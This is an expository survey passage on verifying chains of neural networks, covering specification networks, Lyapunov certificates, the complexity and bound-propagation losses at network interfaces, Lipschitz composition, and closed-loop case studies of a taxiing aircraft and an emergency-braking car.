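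(input condition) ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ not (output condition).

If there are none, the specification holds. (The theorem in the paper has this the wrong way round, apparently by a slip.)

They chose the solver Marabou, whose standard version could not take queries about several networks at that time. They extended its input language, added a record of which variable belongs to which network, and changed its reports so that a counterexample could include inputs to several networks. The core of the solver needed no substantial change, because a second network only adds more constraints to the logical problem.

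Their experiments used image classifiers, not a car. They trained a classifier f and, for each class c, a detector g, and required f to output c whenever g detected c. They did this for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and for ten kinds of German traffic sign, with the sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The networks were very small, with three hidden layers of at most 12 neurons each. On the digits, the verifier found a counterexample every time except once, when it reached the 30-minute limit. On the traffic signs, it proved the specification for every network.

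Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the traffic sign result, but the detector g may also never output "yes", which would make the specification true whatever f outputs. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the detectors. The specification covers every possible input, including noise, so it's surprising that two separately trained networks never produce the forbidden combination of outputs. One extra query, testing whether any input makes g output "yes", would rule this explanation out if it found one.

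The same framework can restrict the inputs with a filter instead of a generator. Here g is a whole autoencoder, and the specification applies only to images x for which g(x) is within a small distance ε of x. Autoencoders usually reproduce familiar images well and strange ones badly, so this condition exempts random static. Unlike a decoder placed in front, the filter also allows images near those the autoencoder can produce. But every pixel remains an input to the verifier, whereas a generator can reduce the input to a few numbers.

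Xie and colleagues tried the filter with a requirement that the classifier be confident in its answer. Every network failed, on both digits and traffic signs. When they removed the filter for the digits, they could not find any counterexamples that resembled the original data. They describe the counterexamples found with the filter as far more meaningful, but they show only two.

### When the added network is wrong

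A stop sign detector is a neural network with its own faults, which carry over into any specification that relies on it. Xie and colleagues propose making the detector's faults independent of the controller's. They call it crucial to train the two networks on different data, and also recommend using different architectures and training settings. They suggest that researchers and companies could share specification networks in public repositories, and that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks.

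If the detector answers "yes" when there is no sign, the verifier may report an image on which the controller was right not to brake. That wastes time and blocks the proof, but a person can look at the image and see that the detector was wrong. Missing a real sign is worse, because the specification then requires nothing of the controller on that image. If the controller also misses the sign, the car doesn't brake and the proof still succeeds.

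This dangerous case occurs only when both networks fail on the same image, so independence is the right goal, but it only makes shared failures rarer. The proof then covers only the images on which the detector works, not every image, and somebody still has to estimate how often the detector fails. The digit experiments also didn't follow the advice on architecture very closely, since the classifier and the detector both had three hidden layers of ten neurons.

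### Networks built by hand

If the condition has a formula but verifiers do not accept it, the added network can compute the condition exactly, which avoids the problem of a faulty network. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, construct such networks by setting the weights by hand instead of training them. An input network turns a box into the set of inputs that the specification allows. An output network turns the results into a single number, which is at least 0 exactly when the results are acceptable. A verifier then only has to show that this number is never negative for inputs from the box.

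Take monotonicity, the requirement that one output of N must not rise when one of its inputs rises. This concerns pairs of inputs in which the second has the larger value at the chosen position, and a box cannot express "larger than". So the verifier starts with two values that vary independently, and the input network sorts them. Given 0.7 and 0.2, it puts 0.2 in the first input and 0.7 in the second. Sorting needs only a maximum and a minimum, and a ReLU network can compute both exactly, because

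max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

N then runs on both inputs, and the output network subtracts the second result from the first. The paper's theorem is that N meets the original specification if and only if the combined network's output is at least 0 everywhere in the box.

Maxima and minima can also express "or" and "and". In the stop sign rule, let s be a score that is positive when the detector answers "yes", and let b be a score that is at least 0 when the controller brakes. The rule is that s is not positive or b is not negative, which holds exactly when max(−s, b) ≥ 0. Adding this last step makes the controller and detector the first part of an ordinary chain with one output. The detector can still be wrong, because only the logic around it is exact. Boetius and Leue published no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how much the extra layers slow a verifier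 down.

Results on ml4acopf, a benchmark from electrical engineering, suggest that an exact formula can still be hard to verify. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, one network predicts how to run a power grid for a given demand, and a second component computes how far the prediction violates the limits on power flow, generation and voltage. The proposers put this calculation in the network because it needs sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 did not support. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 63 of the 69 instances, PyRAT 39 and NNV 17.

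### A learned score for a controller

Some specifications concern what happens over many steps. For example, a drone may have to return to a steady hover from any nearby state. A verifier can't check an unlimited number of steps, but it can check a single step if someone supplies a suitable score, which control theorists call a Lyapunov function. The score is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it has to fall at each step, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

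It is often hard to find a Lyapunov function by hand, so researchers train a network V to be one, together with the controller u. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, work with a known rule d for how the system moves. From state x, the controller chooses u(x), the next state is x′ = d(x, u(x)), and V scores x′. The chain therefore runs from the controller through the rule of motion to V. Let B be a box of states that contains the target, ρ a threshold, and κ a number between 0 and 1. The condition is:

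for every x in B with V(x) < ρ, V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B.

Checking one step is enough because the condition can be applied again. If it holds at x, then x′ is also in B and scores below ρ, so the score falls again at the next step. After t steps the score is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero. The state must then approach the target, the only place where V is zero.

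The |x| chain from earlier can serve as V for a system whose state is a single number and whose target is 0. Suppose the next state is x + u(x), B runs from −1 to 1, and ρ = 1. With the controller u(x) = −0.5x, the next state is 0.5x, so V halves at every step and the condition holds with κ = 0.5. With u(x) = −2.5x, the controller overshoots the target and the next state is −1.5x, so V grows and the condition fails.

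A faulty V is much less dangerous than a faulty stop sign detector, because if training produces a bad V, the proof fails. Any V that is zero at the target, is positive elsewhere and meets the condition proves that the system is stable. Shi and colleagues construct V so that the first two properties always hold, and the verifier checks the third.

For the verifier, they fold the whole condition into one number:

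s(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + E(x′) }.

Here E(x′) adds up how far each entry of x′ lies outside B. The first term is zero or negative when x scores ρ or more, and the condition then requires nothing. The second term is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the score has fallen enough and x′ is still in B. So the condition holds if s(x) ≤ 0 for every x in B. Like Boetius and Leue's output networks, s expresses exact logic using maxima and minima, but s contains a learned network.

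The property is trivial to satisfy if V is at least ρ almost everywhere, because hardly any states then meet the condition V(x) < ρ and the proof covers almost nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards a large region of states with V(x) < ρ, and any result of this kind should include the size of that region.

Earlier methods trained u and V by repeatedly searching for states that broke the condition and retraining on them. That removes the counterexamples a search can find, but the resulting networks may be slow to verify. Shi and colleagues also train on the upper bounds that a verifier computes for s over small boxes of states, and split any box whose bound is still positive. They compared this with the best previous method on a model of a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, moving in two dimensions. When the controller received the true state, verification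 time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and the guaranteed region was 16 times larger. When it received only an estimate, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times larger.

The α,β-CROWN team turned this work into LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark for the 2025 competition. They replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the controller, the motion model and V are all ReLU networks. Each instance covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 instances and found counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool scored a point, although PyRAT's developers had entered it in every benchmark.

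This result is less impressive than it sounds, because α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed the benchmark and the network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. The proofs also concern the approximate quadrotor, and they would apply to the original equations only if someone bounded the error of the network that replaced them. The random rings may not cover the whole region around the target, so the 68 proofs do not necessarily together guarantee stability. The team also found that a new technique, which discards parts of subproblems during branch and bound, could cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

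More tools handled a related benchmark, cersyve, in which the learned score is a safety certificate, a network that marks some states as safe. The specification requires that the marked states obey the safety constraints and that the system never leaves those states. Kaulen and colleagues list 12 instances with two to six state variables, each supplied as one network that already contains the controller and the motion. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, NeuralSAT ten and PyRAT eight. CORA solved 11, but the penalty for its one incorrect result left it with −40 points.

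## Why is the chain harder to check than each network alone?

Proofs that f and g each meet their own specifications may not be enough to settle whether the chain g∘f meets its specification. Sometimes checking the chain takes little extra work, but it can also take far longer than checking both networks separately.

### The cases multiply

If f has n ReLUs and g has m, checking them separately involves at most 2^n + 2^m combinations of active and inactive phases. In the chain, any combination in f might occur with any combination in g, so the maximum is 2^n × 2^m = 2^(n+m). With 20 ReLUs in each network, the maximum is about 2.1 million combinations for the separate checks and 1.1 trillion for the chain.

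These are upper limits, and the real counts are often much smaller. The |x| chain has three ReLUs and so up to eight combinations, but apart from the borderline at x = 0 only two of them occur, one for positive x and one for negative x. A verifier can discard the other six cheaply if it has good bounds on the interface. (As the next part shows, a chain makes good bounds hard to get.)

Searching for a counterexample is a reachability problem, which means deciding whether any allowed input to a network gives an output that meets a given condition. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer always has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The input itself is an obvious certificate for reachability, but one then has to show that its numbers don't need too many digits.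 *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this difficulty by using a phase for each ReLU as the certificate. Once the phases are fixed, every remaining constraint is linear, so linear programming can solve the rest in polynomial time.

The same argument shows that reachability for g∘f is also in NP, since one can guess the n + m phases and solve one linear program. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows membership in NP by translating a network into a linear arithmetic formula that is at most polynomially longer. Two such formulas that share the interface variables describe a chain, and their total length is just the sum of their lengths.

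NP-completeness applies to f, g and g∘f alike, so it does not explain why the chain is harder to check than its parts. It is also a worst-case result, and any particular chain may be easy. But every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, so adding g's ReLUs to f's can multiply the work.

Making the layers narrow doesn't help much. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that reachability stays NP-complete when no layer has more than four units. With one unit per layer it takes polynomial time, and the case of two is open. They conclude that worst-case difficulty grows with depth, or with the number of steps, and not with width. A chain is deeper than each of its networks, so by this reasoning its worst case is harder. They warn that their analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

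When a network repeatedly feeds its output back to itself, as a controller in a closed loop effectively does, the difficulty of checking it depends on how the number of steps is specified. Bournez and colleagues ask whether the state can enter a given region within T steps. If the length of the problem statement grows in proportion to T, as it does when all T copies of the network are written out, the problem is still NP-complete. If T is instead written as a binary number, 20 digits are enough to specify a chain of a million networks, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which is provably harder than anything in NP. With no limit on T, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case.

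The proof builds a network that simulates a computer. It stores a string of bits as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. For example, 01 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. A number that starts with the digit 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and one that starts with 3 lies between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a ReLU network, which can compute only continuous functions, read the first bit exactly. A separate output flags any starting number that turns out to contain a forbidden digit. Each pass through the network performs part of a step of the computation, and the state eventually enters the chosen region if and only if the computation halts.

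This construction needs exact arithmetic because each move along the string multiplies the number, and any error in it, by 4. After ten moves, an error is about a million times larger. Four 32-bit numbers have only 2^128 possible combined values, so a deployed loop must eventually repeat itself. The question can therefore be answered in principle, but there are far too many values to enumerate. Bournez and colleagues also believe that the two harder results would fail for networks that never increase the distance between points.

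### Relations disappear at the interface

Bound propagation avoids going through the cases one by one, but it has its own trouble with chains. Suppose a verifier computes a box for f in the |x| example and hands it to g. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) ranges from 0 to 1, and so does ReLU(−x). The box for the interface is therefore

0 ≤ a ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1.

This is the smallest box that contains every pair f can produce, but it also contains pairs that f never produces, such as (1, 1), because at least one of a and b is always zero. Over the box, a + b can be as large as 2, so the upper bound on g's output is 2. The specification requires at most 1, so the proof fails even though the specification is true. Any fix has to split the inputs or pass information from f to g that a box leaves out.

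The failed proof does not make the method unsound, because a chain of sound steps is itself sound. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) states this for over-approximations in general. Let F be a set that contains f(x) for every allowed x, and let H be a set that contains g(v) for every v in F. Then g(f(x)) is in H for every allowed x. The verifier does not have to determine which vectors in F are actual outputs of f for allowed inputs.

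Tightness does not compose in this way. Take a network with two inputs, a single layer and no ReLUs:

s(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂).

The network s maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, both outputs lie between −2 and 2, and no smaller box contains them. Running s twice gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true range of each output is still −2 to 2. A verifier that passes only a box from one copy to the next computes a range of −4 to 4. After ten copies, the true range is −32 to 32, but the verifier computes −1,024 to 1,024.

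A theorem in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* by Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) explains the pattern. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and inputs that can vary by ε in each direction, the smallest box around the final output has half-width |W₂W₁|ε. Passing boxes from layer to layer gives |W₂||W₁|ε instead, which can be larger because taking absolute values first prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. The two agree for every input box only if, for each input and output, all the nonzero paths between them through the interface have the same sign. In the doubled network, x₂ reaches the first output by two paths with weights 1 and −1, so the condition fails.

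Boxes are exact for each copy of s alone, but they become loose when the two are joined. So two teams can each train a network for which boxes are exact, and the chain can still have loose bounds. Mao and colleagues also prove that for linear networks with random initial weights, the ratio of the smallest box to the computed one shrinks exponentially with depth. Training on box bounds raises this ratio but reduces accuracy somewhat, and they found the same in experiments with ReLU networks.

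Mirman and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no choice of f and g makes boxes sufficient. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output should be negative near −2, positive near 0 and negative near 2, with each region reaching halfway to the next point. A network with one hidden layer can do this perfectly, but for any ReLU network, including a chain, boxes fail to prove the correct sign on at least one interval inside those regions.

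The proof relies on the output having to cross zero at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same value at two inputs, there is an interval strictly between them whose computed box contains that value. So for some interval strictly inside −1 to 1, the computed box contains 0, and the verifier cannot prove that the output is positive there, although it is. The |x| chain, for example, outputs 1 at both −1 and 1. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, its true output never exceeds 0.5, but in the box at the interface, a and b can each reach 0.5, so the computed upper limit is 1.

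More precise over-approximations help, but only to a limited extent. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that approximate each ReLU separately, including the linear bounds described earlier. The more precise methods can handle more functions of one variable exactly. But for some simple functions of several variables, even the most precise of these methods cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes them. Considering several ReLUs together removes this obstacle. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that such a method bounds exactly. This is of limited use for verifying a chain, because the verifier has to check f and g as given and cannot replace them with networks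 that are easier to analyse. The same paper proves that the method is still incomplete for networks in general, even if it uses the tightest possible convex set for each layer.

A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, which can make it too coarse to prove a specification. Suppose that g, the second network in the |x| example, instead computes the smaller of its two inputs, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), which needs no further adjustment here because a is never negative. One of a and b is always zero, so the chain outputs 0 for every x. Yet no convex set at the interface, however tightly it fits, can prove that the output is at most 0.1. The interface values include (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any convex set that contains them all also contains the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where g outputs 0.5. An analysis that covered both networks at once could prove this specification,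 but the incompleteness result extends to methods that cover any fixed number of layers. A verifier then has to split the problem into cases, which brings back the growth described above.

This kind of loss also affects practical systems. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues) verifies a program that drives a vehicle across a grid, using a network to choose each move from a list numbered 0 to 7. In one example state, the network can choose only move 1 or move 7. If the analysis of the surrounding program can record only a single interval, it has to record "1 to 7", which adds five moves that the network would never choose in that state. Single intervals were too imprecise to prove safety in the benchmark, so the paper uses an over-approximation that can hold several separate boxes. The second component here is an ordinary program,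 but an interface between two networks can lose information in the same way.

### Nobody can say what the interface should contain

To check g on its own, we have to specify which inputs it should expect. For the image-based controller in the taxiing example, no formula defines which images show a runway, and nobody could list them all, because 128 pixels with 256 shades of grey each allow about 10^308 images. The vector passed from an encoder to a decoder is even harder to specify, because a person cannot judge it by eye.

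One option is to assume nothing about the vectors g receives and require it to meet the specification on every possible one. This is sound but usually fails. In the |x| example, g(100, 100) = 200, so g breaks the specification on its own although the chain meets it. Christakis and colleagues tried the equivalent for their vehicle by letting the network return any move. Even the most precise analysis of the program then could not prove that the vehicle avoids a crash, because some sequence of moves drives it into a wall.

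Another common approach is to approximate the inputs a network will meet in operation by small regions around each training example. Cordeiro and colleagues note that people usually do this because those inputs have no precise mathematical definition in most cases. This is a reasonable compromise for a single network. In a chain, however, f may turn an allowed input into a vector outside all the regions around g's training examples, so g receives an input that the proof about g does not cover.

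The ideal assumption would be the exact set of vectors that f produces from allowed inputs. But describing that set can be as complicated as describing f itself, with a separate piece for each combination of phases, so using it is much like checking the whole chain. A useful condition must be simpler than this set, contain all of it, and exclude every vector on which g would fail. A person can often find such a condition for two numbers by drawing a picture, but for 128 pixels there may be no simple condition that works and no obvious place to start looking.

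### Separate guarantees may not fit together

Some properties can be stated naturally at every interface, and local robustness is the main example. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input x̂ if every x within ε of x̂ gives an output within δ of f(x̂). One can state this for a decoder as easily as for an encoder, without knowing what the vector between them means.

Separate results about f and g can be combined only if f's output variation fits inside g's certified radius. Suppose that inputs within ε = 0.1 of x̂ can move f's output by up to 0.3, and that g's output is certified to change by at most 0.05 as long as its input stays within a radius r of f(x̂). If r = 0.5, every vector that f produces from the allowed inputs is inside the certified radius, so the chain's output changes by at most 0.05. If r = 0.2, some of those vectors may lie outside the radius,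 so the two results do not bound the chain's output, as with the one-metre and half-metre proofs earlier.

A chain can fail to be robust even when each network has its own certificate. Let f(x) = 3x and g(v) = 10 × ReLU(v − 0.2), with x̂ = 0. We can certify that f's output changes by at most 0.3 on inputs within 0.1 of zero, and that g's output doesn't change at all on inputs within 0.2 of zero. But at x = 0.1 the chain outputs 10 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1, up from 0 at x = 0. If g were zero everywhere, the same certificates would hold and the chain's output would never change. The certificates alone therefore can't determine whether the chain is robust.

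The comparison is easy to get wrong in two ways, even when the certified radius r looks large enough. First, the certificate for g may be centred on the wrong point. People normally certify g around examples from its own test set, but the chain needs a certificate around f(x̂). If the certified example is a distance d from f(x̂), the requirement becomes d + 0.3 ≤ r. Second, the two distances may use different measures. If each of 128 pixels can change by 0.01, the largest single change is 0.01, but the Euclidean distance can reach 0.01 × √128, or about 0.11. A radius of 0.05 would cover the largest single change but not the Euclidean distance.

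A Lipschitz constant avoids choosing a radius. It is a number L such that

distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L × distance between x and y

for all inputs x and y. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then f stretches any change by at most L_f and g stretches the result by at most L_g. The chain therefore has the constant L_g × L_f. This bound is always valid, and anybody can compute it from two numbers without seeing the networks.

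The product of the two networks' Lipschitz constants can also be too loose to prove the specification. In the |x| example, f has constant 1 and g has constant √2, because moving a and b together by the same amount changes a + b by √2 times the distance moved. The chain outputs 0 at x = 0, so the product, about 1.41, proves that its output is at most 1.41 for x between −1 and 1, but the specification requires at most 1. The true constant of |x| is 1, which would prove the specification. The product is larger because it assumes that f can change a and b together, in the direction to which g is most sensitive, and f never does that.

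The product of two networks' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the Lipschitz constant of the chain. If f multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 0.1, and g multiplies its first by 0.1 and its second by 3, the chain multiplies both inputs by 0.3, so its constant is 0.3. The constants of f and g are both 3, so their product is 9, which is 30 times too high.

Better estimates carry more than one number from one stage to the next. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) computes an upper bound layer by layer, passing a matrix forward. The matrix records roughly how much the layers so far can stretch a change in each direction, so there is no need to assume the worst direction at the next layer. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024)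 uses a similar recursion, treating each layer as one time step of a changing system, and extends it to convolutional layers.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared their estimates with the product of the individual layers' constants, on random networks with 80 units per layer. Their estimate was 0.77 times the product with 20 layers and 0.56 times with 100 layers. Their method took under three minutes on a laptop for the 100-layer network, while the standard method, which solves one large problem for the whole network, exceeded the 15-minute limit at 30 layers.

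One comparison with ECLipsE is closer to a chain. To save time, the standard method can cut a network into smaller ones and multiply their constants. On a network with 50 layers of 150 units, this gave an estimate of 0.758 times the product over all the layers, while ECLipsE on the uncut network gave 0.744. Multiplying at a few joins made the estimate about 2 per cent higher. That is encouraging for a chain of two or three networks, but the weights were random, so no part had a particular tendency to shrink what the part before it had stretched. Networks trained to work together, such as an encoder and its decoder, may well behave differently.

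A later paper, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), reports far bigger gaps. It estimates the constant only for inputs within a chosen distance of a given point. On one 40-layer network, its bound was more than 10^7 times smaller than the one obtained by cutting the network into ten-layer pieces and multiplying their constants. On another network, with 60 layers, it was more than 10^9 times smaller. Most of the difference probably comes from the restriction to nearby inputs and not from avoiding the multiplication, since the older constants have to hold for every possible input.

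Results on a 30-layer network illustrate how much the restriction can matter. The product over the layers was 3.07 × 10^10, while the gradient at the chosen point, which is a lower limit on the true constant nearby, was 0.0015. As the region shrank, the local upper bound fell close to 0.0015. For a trained digit classifier, the local bounds certified perturbations 6.14 times larger on average than the product did.

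A chain can also use local constants, but they require the same care as robustness radii. A local constant for g holds in some region of the interface, so one can multiply it by f's constant only after proving that f's outputs stay inside that region.

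## What happens when the chain is merged and checked as one network?

The most direct way to check g∘f is to join f's output to g's input in a single file and run an ordinary verifier on it. The merged network has f's inputs and g's outputs, and the interface becomes a hidden layer. A verifier can do a lot more with the merged file than with two separate files, although, as critics of merging point out, nobody deploys the merged file.

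### What the verifier gains

In the |x| chain, a box at the interface gave an upper limit of 2 on the output, which was too high to prove the specification. A verifier that carries linear functions of the input through the merged network gets a better answer. For x between −1 and 1, either ReLU in f can change phase, so the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When g adds the two lines, x cancels and the limit is exactly 1, which proves the specification without any splitting. This works because both lines are functions of the same x, a relation that a box leaves out.

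Splitting also becomes more powerful. In the earlier variant, where g outputs the smaller of a and b, no convex set at the interface could prove that the output is at most 0.1. In the merged network, a single split at x = 0 fixes the phase of every ReLU in both networks, which makes the output exactly 0 on each side.

Merging improves the result when the verifier passes more than boxes between layers, because it can then keep that extra information across the join. A verifier that passes only boxes would compute 2 again.

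Merging a generator in front of the network also reduces the number of inputs, because the pixels become hidden values that the verifier never has to split. Cutting two inputs into 128 parts each gives 16,384 pieces, which is manageable, but cutting each of 128 pixels into two parts gives about 3 × 10^38.

### Taxiing with four inputs

Katz and colleagues used this idea to verify the taxiing aircraft described earlier, a Cessna moving at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

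Convolutional networks generate better images, but most verifiers at the time needed fully connected layers with ReLUs. So the team trained a convolutional generator first, then trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate it. They also tried training the small network directly against a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. That version seemed to generate only the stretches between the dashes of the centre line.

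The merged network consists of the small generator, the camera network and the steering rule. Its inputs are the position p, the heading error θ and two latent variables, and its output is the steering angle φ. A verifier can bound φ for a single decision, but the two properties of interest concern the whole journey:

- P1: the aircraft never leaves the runway, so p stays within 10 metres of the centre line.
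- P2: the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre.

To get from single decisions to journeys, Katz and colleagues use a grid. They divide the states, with p from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30 to 30 degrees, into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest φ over every state in the cell and every setting of the latent variables. (The verifier is a modified version of DeepZ, which propagates zonotopes, combined with branch and bound on the inputs.) The rule of motion then gives the possible next states:

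p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres), and Δt is the time step. Sine and tangent both increase over the relevant range, so the largest θ and φ give the largest next heading, and the smallest θ and φ give the smallest. The result is a rectangle of next states, and every cell that overlaps it counts as a possible successor.

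After that, the remaining steps use only a graph of 16,384 cells, not the networks. For P1, one marks all the cells beyond 10 metres, then repeatedly marks any cell with a marked successor until no new marks appear. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell is certain to stay on the runway. A marked cell is inconclusive, because some of the successors in the graph may be unreachable in reality. For P2, one starts with a set of cells and follows their successors until the set stops changing.

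The controller passed both tests. The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn back. When the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of states it can reach shrinks to a small region around the centre line and stops changing after 16 seconds.

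These guarantees hold for images that the generator can draw, and the team narrowed that set partway through. The first verification results showed that the generator often drew faulty images near the edge of its latent range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. With two latent variables, that removes 36 per cent of the settings. Verifying a controller on faulty pictures would be pointless, so this seems reasonable, but it does mean that the proof assumes a bit more than the original set-up did. (Their measure of how well the generator covers the training images hardly got worse.)

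### Where the grid method loses precision

The grid method merges the networks but leaves the rule of motion outside, so relations are still lost between the merged network and that rule. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) trace the resulting slack to what they call one-step error and multi-step error.

One-step error arises within a single control period. The largest next heading combines the largest θ in the cell with the largest φ. But the controller steers against the error, so φ is largest where θ is smallest, and the two never occur together. Suppose that the camera network's estimates are perfect and the controller holds each steering angle for one second. For small angles, the next heading is then roughly

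θ + φ = θ − 0.74p − 0.44θ = 0.56θ − 0.74p.

Over one grid cell, this covers a range of about 0.39 degrees. Treating θ and φ as independent roughly doubles the range, to about 0.80 degrees.

Multi-step error comes from rounding to whole cells. If the set of next states overlaps a cell only slightly, the method includes the whole cell and starts the next step from all of it. This happens at every step, and the excess accumulates.

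The remedy for one-step error is to put the rule of motion into the chain as well. Let M be the generator, u the controller, d the rule of motion and z the latent variables. One control period is then

next(x, z) = d(x, u(M(x, z))).

The state x appears twice because the motion depends on the current state as well as on the steering. The merged network therefore needs a connection that carries x past the generator and the controller. The verifier then bounds the next state directly, and the two occurrences of x can partly cancel.

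The remedy for multi-step error is unrolling, which means joining several control periods into one larger network. For two periods, the network computes

next(next(x, z₀), z₁),

and the method rounds to cells only once, at the end. Each period gets its own latent variables because the scenery can change between images. Two-step analysis alone would only cover every second moment, so the method also computes a single step from each set to cover the moments in between.

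### Why the tangent produced infinite bounds

For the taxiing aircraft, Cai and colleagues first added the rule of motion as an extra layer and ran α,β-CROWN. The verifier supports sine and tangent, but it failed. The tangent grows without limit as its angle approaches 90 degrees, and the first round of analysis gave bounds on φ so loose that they went past 90 degrees. This made the bound on the next heading infinite.

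The real steering angle doesn't come close to that. Assuming the steering rule works in degrees, accurate estimates never produce an angle above about 21 degrees anywhere on the grid. A layer that limits φ to the front wheel's physical range would presumably have kept the bounds finite, but the paper doesn't mention trying one.

They switched to nnenum, a verifier that can compute the exact outputs of a ReLU network. It represents them as a collection of star sets that record how the outputs depend on the inputs. Within each star set, they then replaced the rule of motion with a linear function plus an interval large enough to contain the approximation error. This never sends a loose range through the tangent, and it keeps the relation between the old state and the new one.

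### How much this helped the taxiing proof

Starting from one cell, the original grid method found 18 possible successors, and adding the rule of motion reduced that to 13. After two steps, the original method found 55, adding the rule of motion reduced that to 40, and also unrolling the two steps reduced it to 25.

For P2, they used the same grid and starting set as Katz and colleagues. The reachable set eventually stopped changing with all three methods:

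| Method | Cells in the final set | Time until it stopped changing |
|---|---|---|
| Original grid method | 661 | 22 s |
| One step, with the rule of motion | 383 | 22 s |
| Two steps unrolled | 240 | 26 s |

The original method's final set is 175 per cent larger than the two-step one. About two thirds of the improvement comes from adding the rule of motion, and the rest from unrolling. (Katz and colleagues had reported 16 seconds for the original method, not 22. Cai and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

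All three methods prove P2 in this example, so the extra precision only sharpens the answer. It matters more on harder problems. With cells twice as wide in both directions, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, which takes longer to bring the aircraft back to the centre, the original method failed and both newer ones succeeded.

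### An emergency brake

In the second case study, a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. A generator uses the true distance and four latent variables to produce an image of the view. The controller estimates the distance from the image, combines it with the car's speed, and outputs a braking force. One version uses convolutional layers and a 32 × 32 greyscale image. The other adds transformer layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, and uses a colour image with 3,072 numbers, 24 times as many as in the taxiing example.

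Exact analysis was infeasible because the networks were too large and used functions other than ReLU. The rule of motion is linear here, with no tangent, so Cai and colleagues could add it as a layer and use α,β-CROWN. For each cell, they ran simulations to find the range where the car ended up, then widened that range cell by cell until the verifier could prove that it contained every outcome.

The grid has 100 × 100 cells and covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. They ran 5,000 simulations in each cell to find unsafe ones. They looked for safe cells by working backwards, removing every cell from which the analysis could not rule out a collision.

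| Controller | Decisions per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

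(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second, but the percentages in its main text show which is which.)

The zero in the first row is surprising because the row includes cars that are 60 metres away and barely moving. The cause is multi-step error. In the cell with the greatest distances and lowest speeds, a car travels at up to 0.3 metres per second. It moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but that is enough to reach the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. The method then has to assume that the car could be anywhere in that cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the car hits the obstacle in the analysis, although it could have covered only about 1.5 metres.

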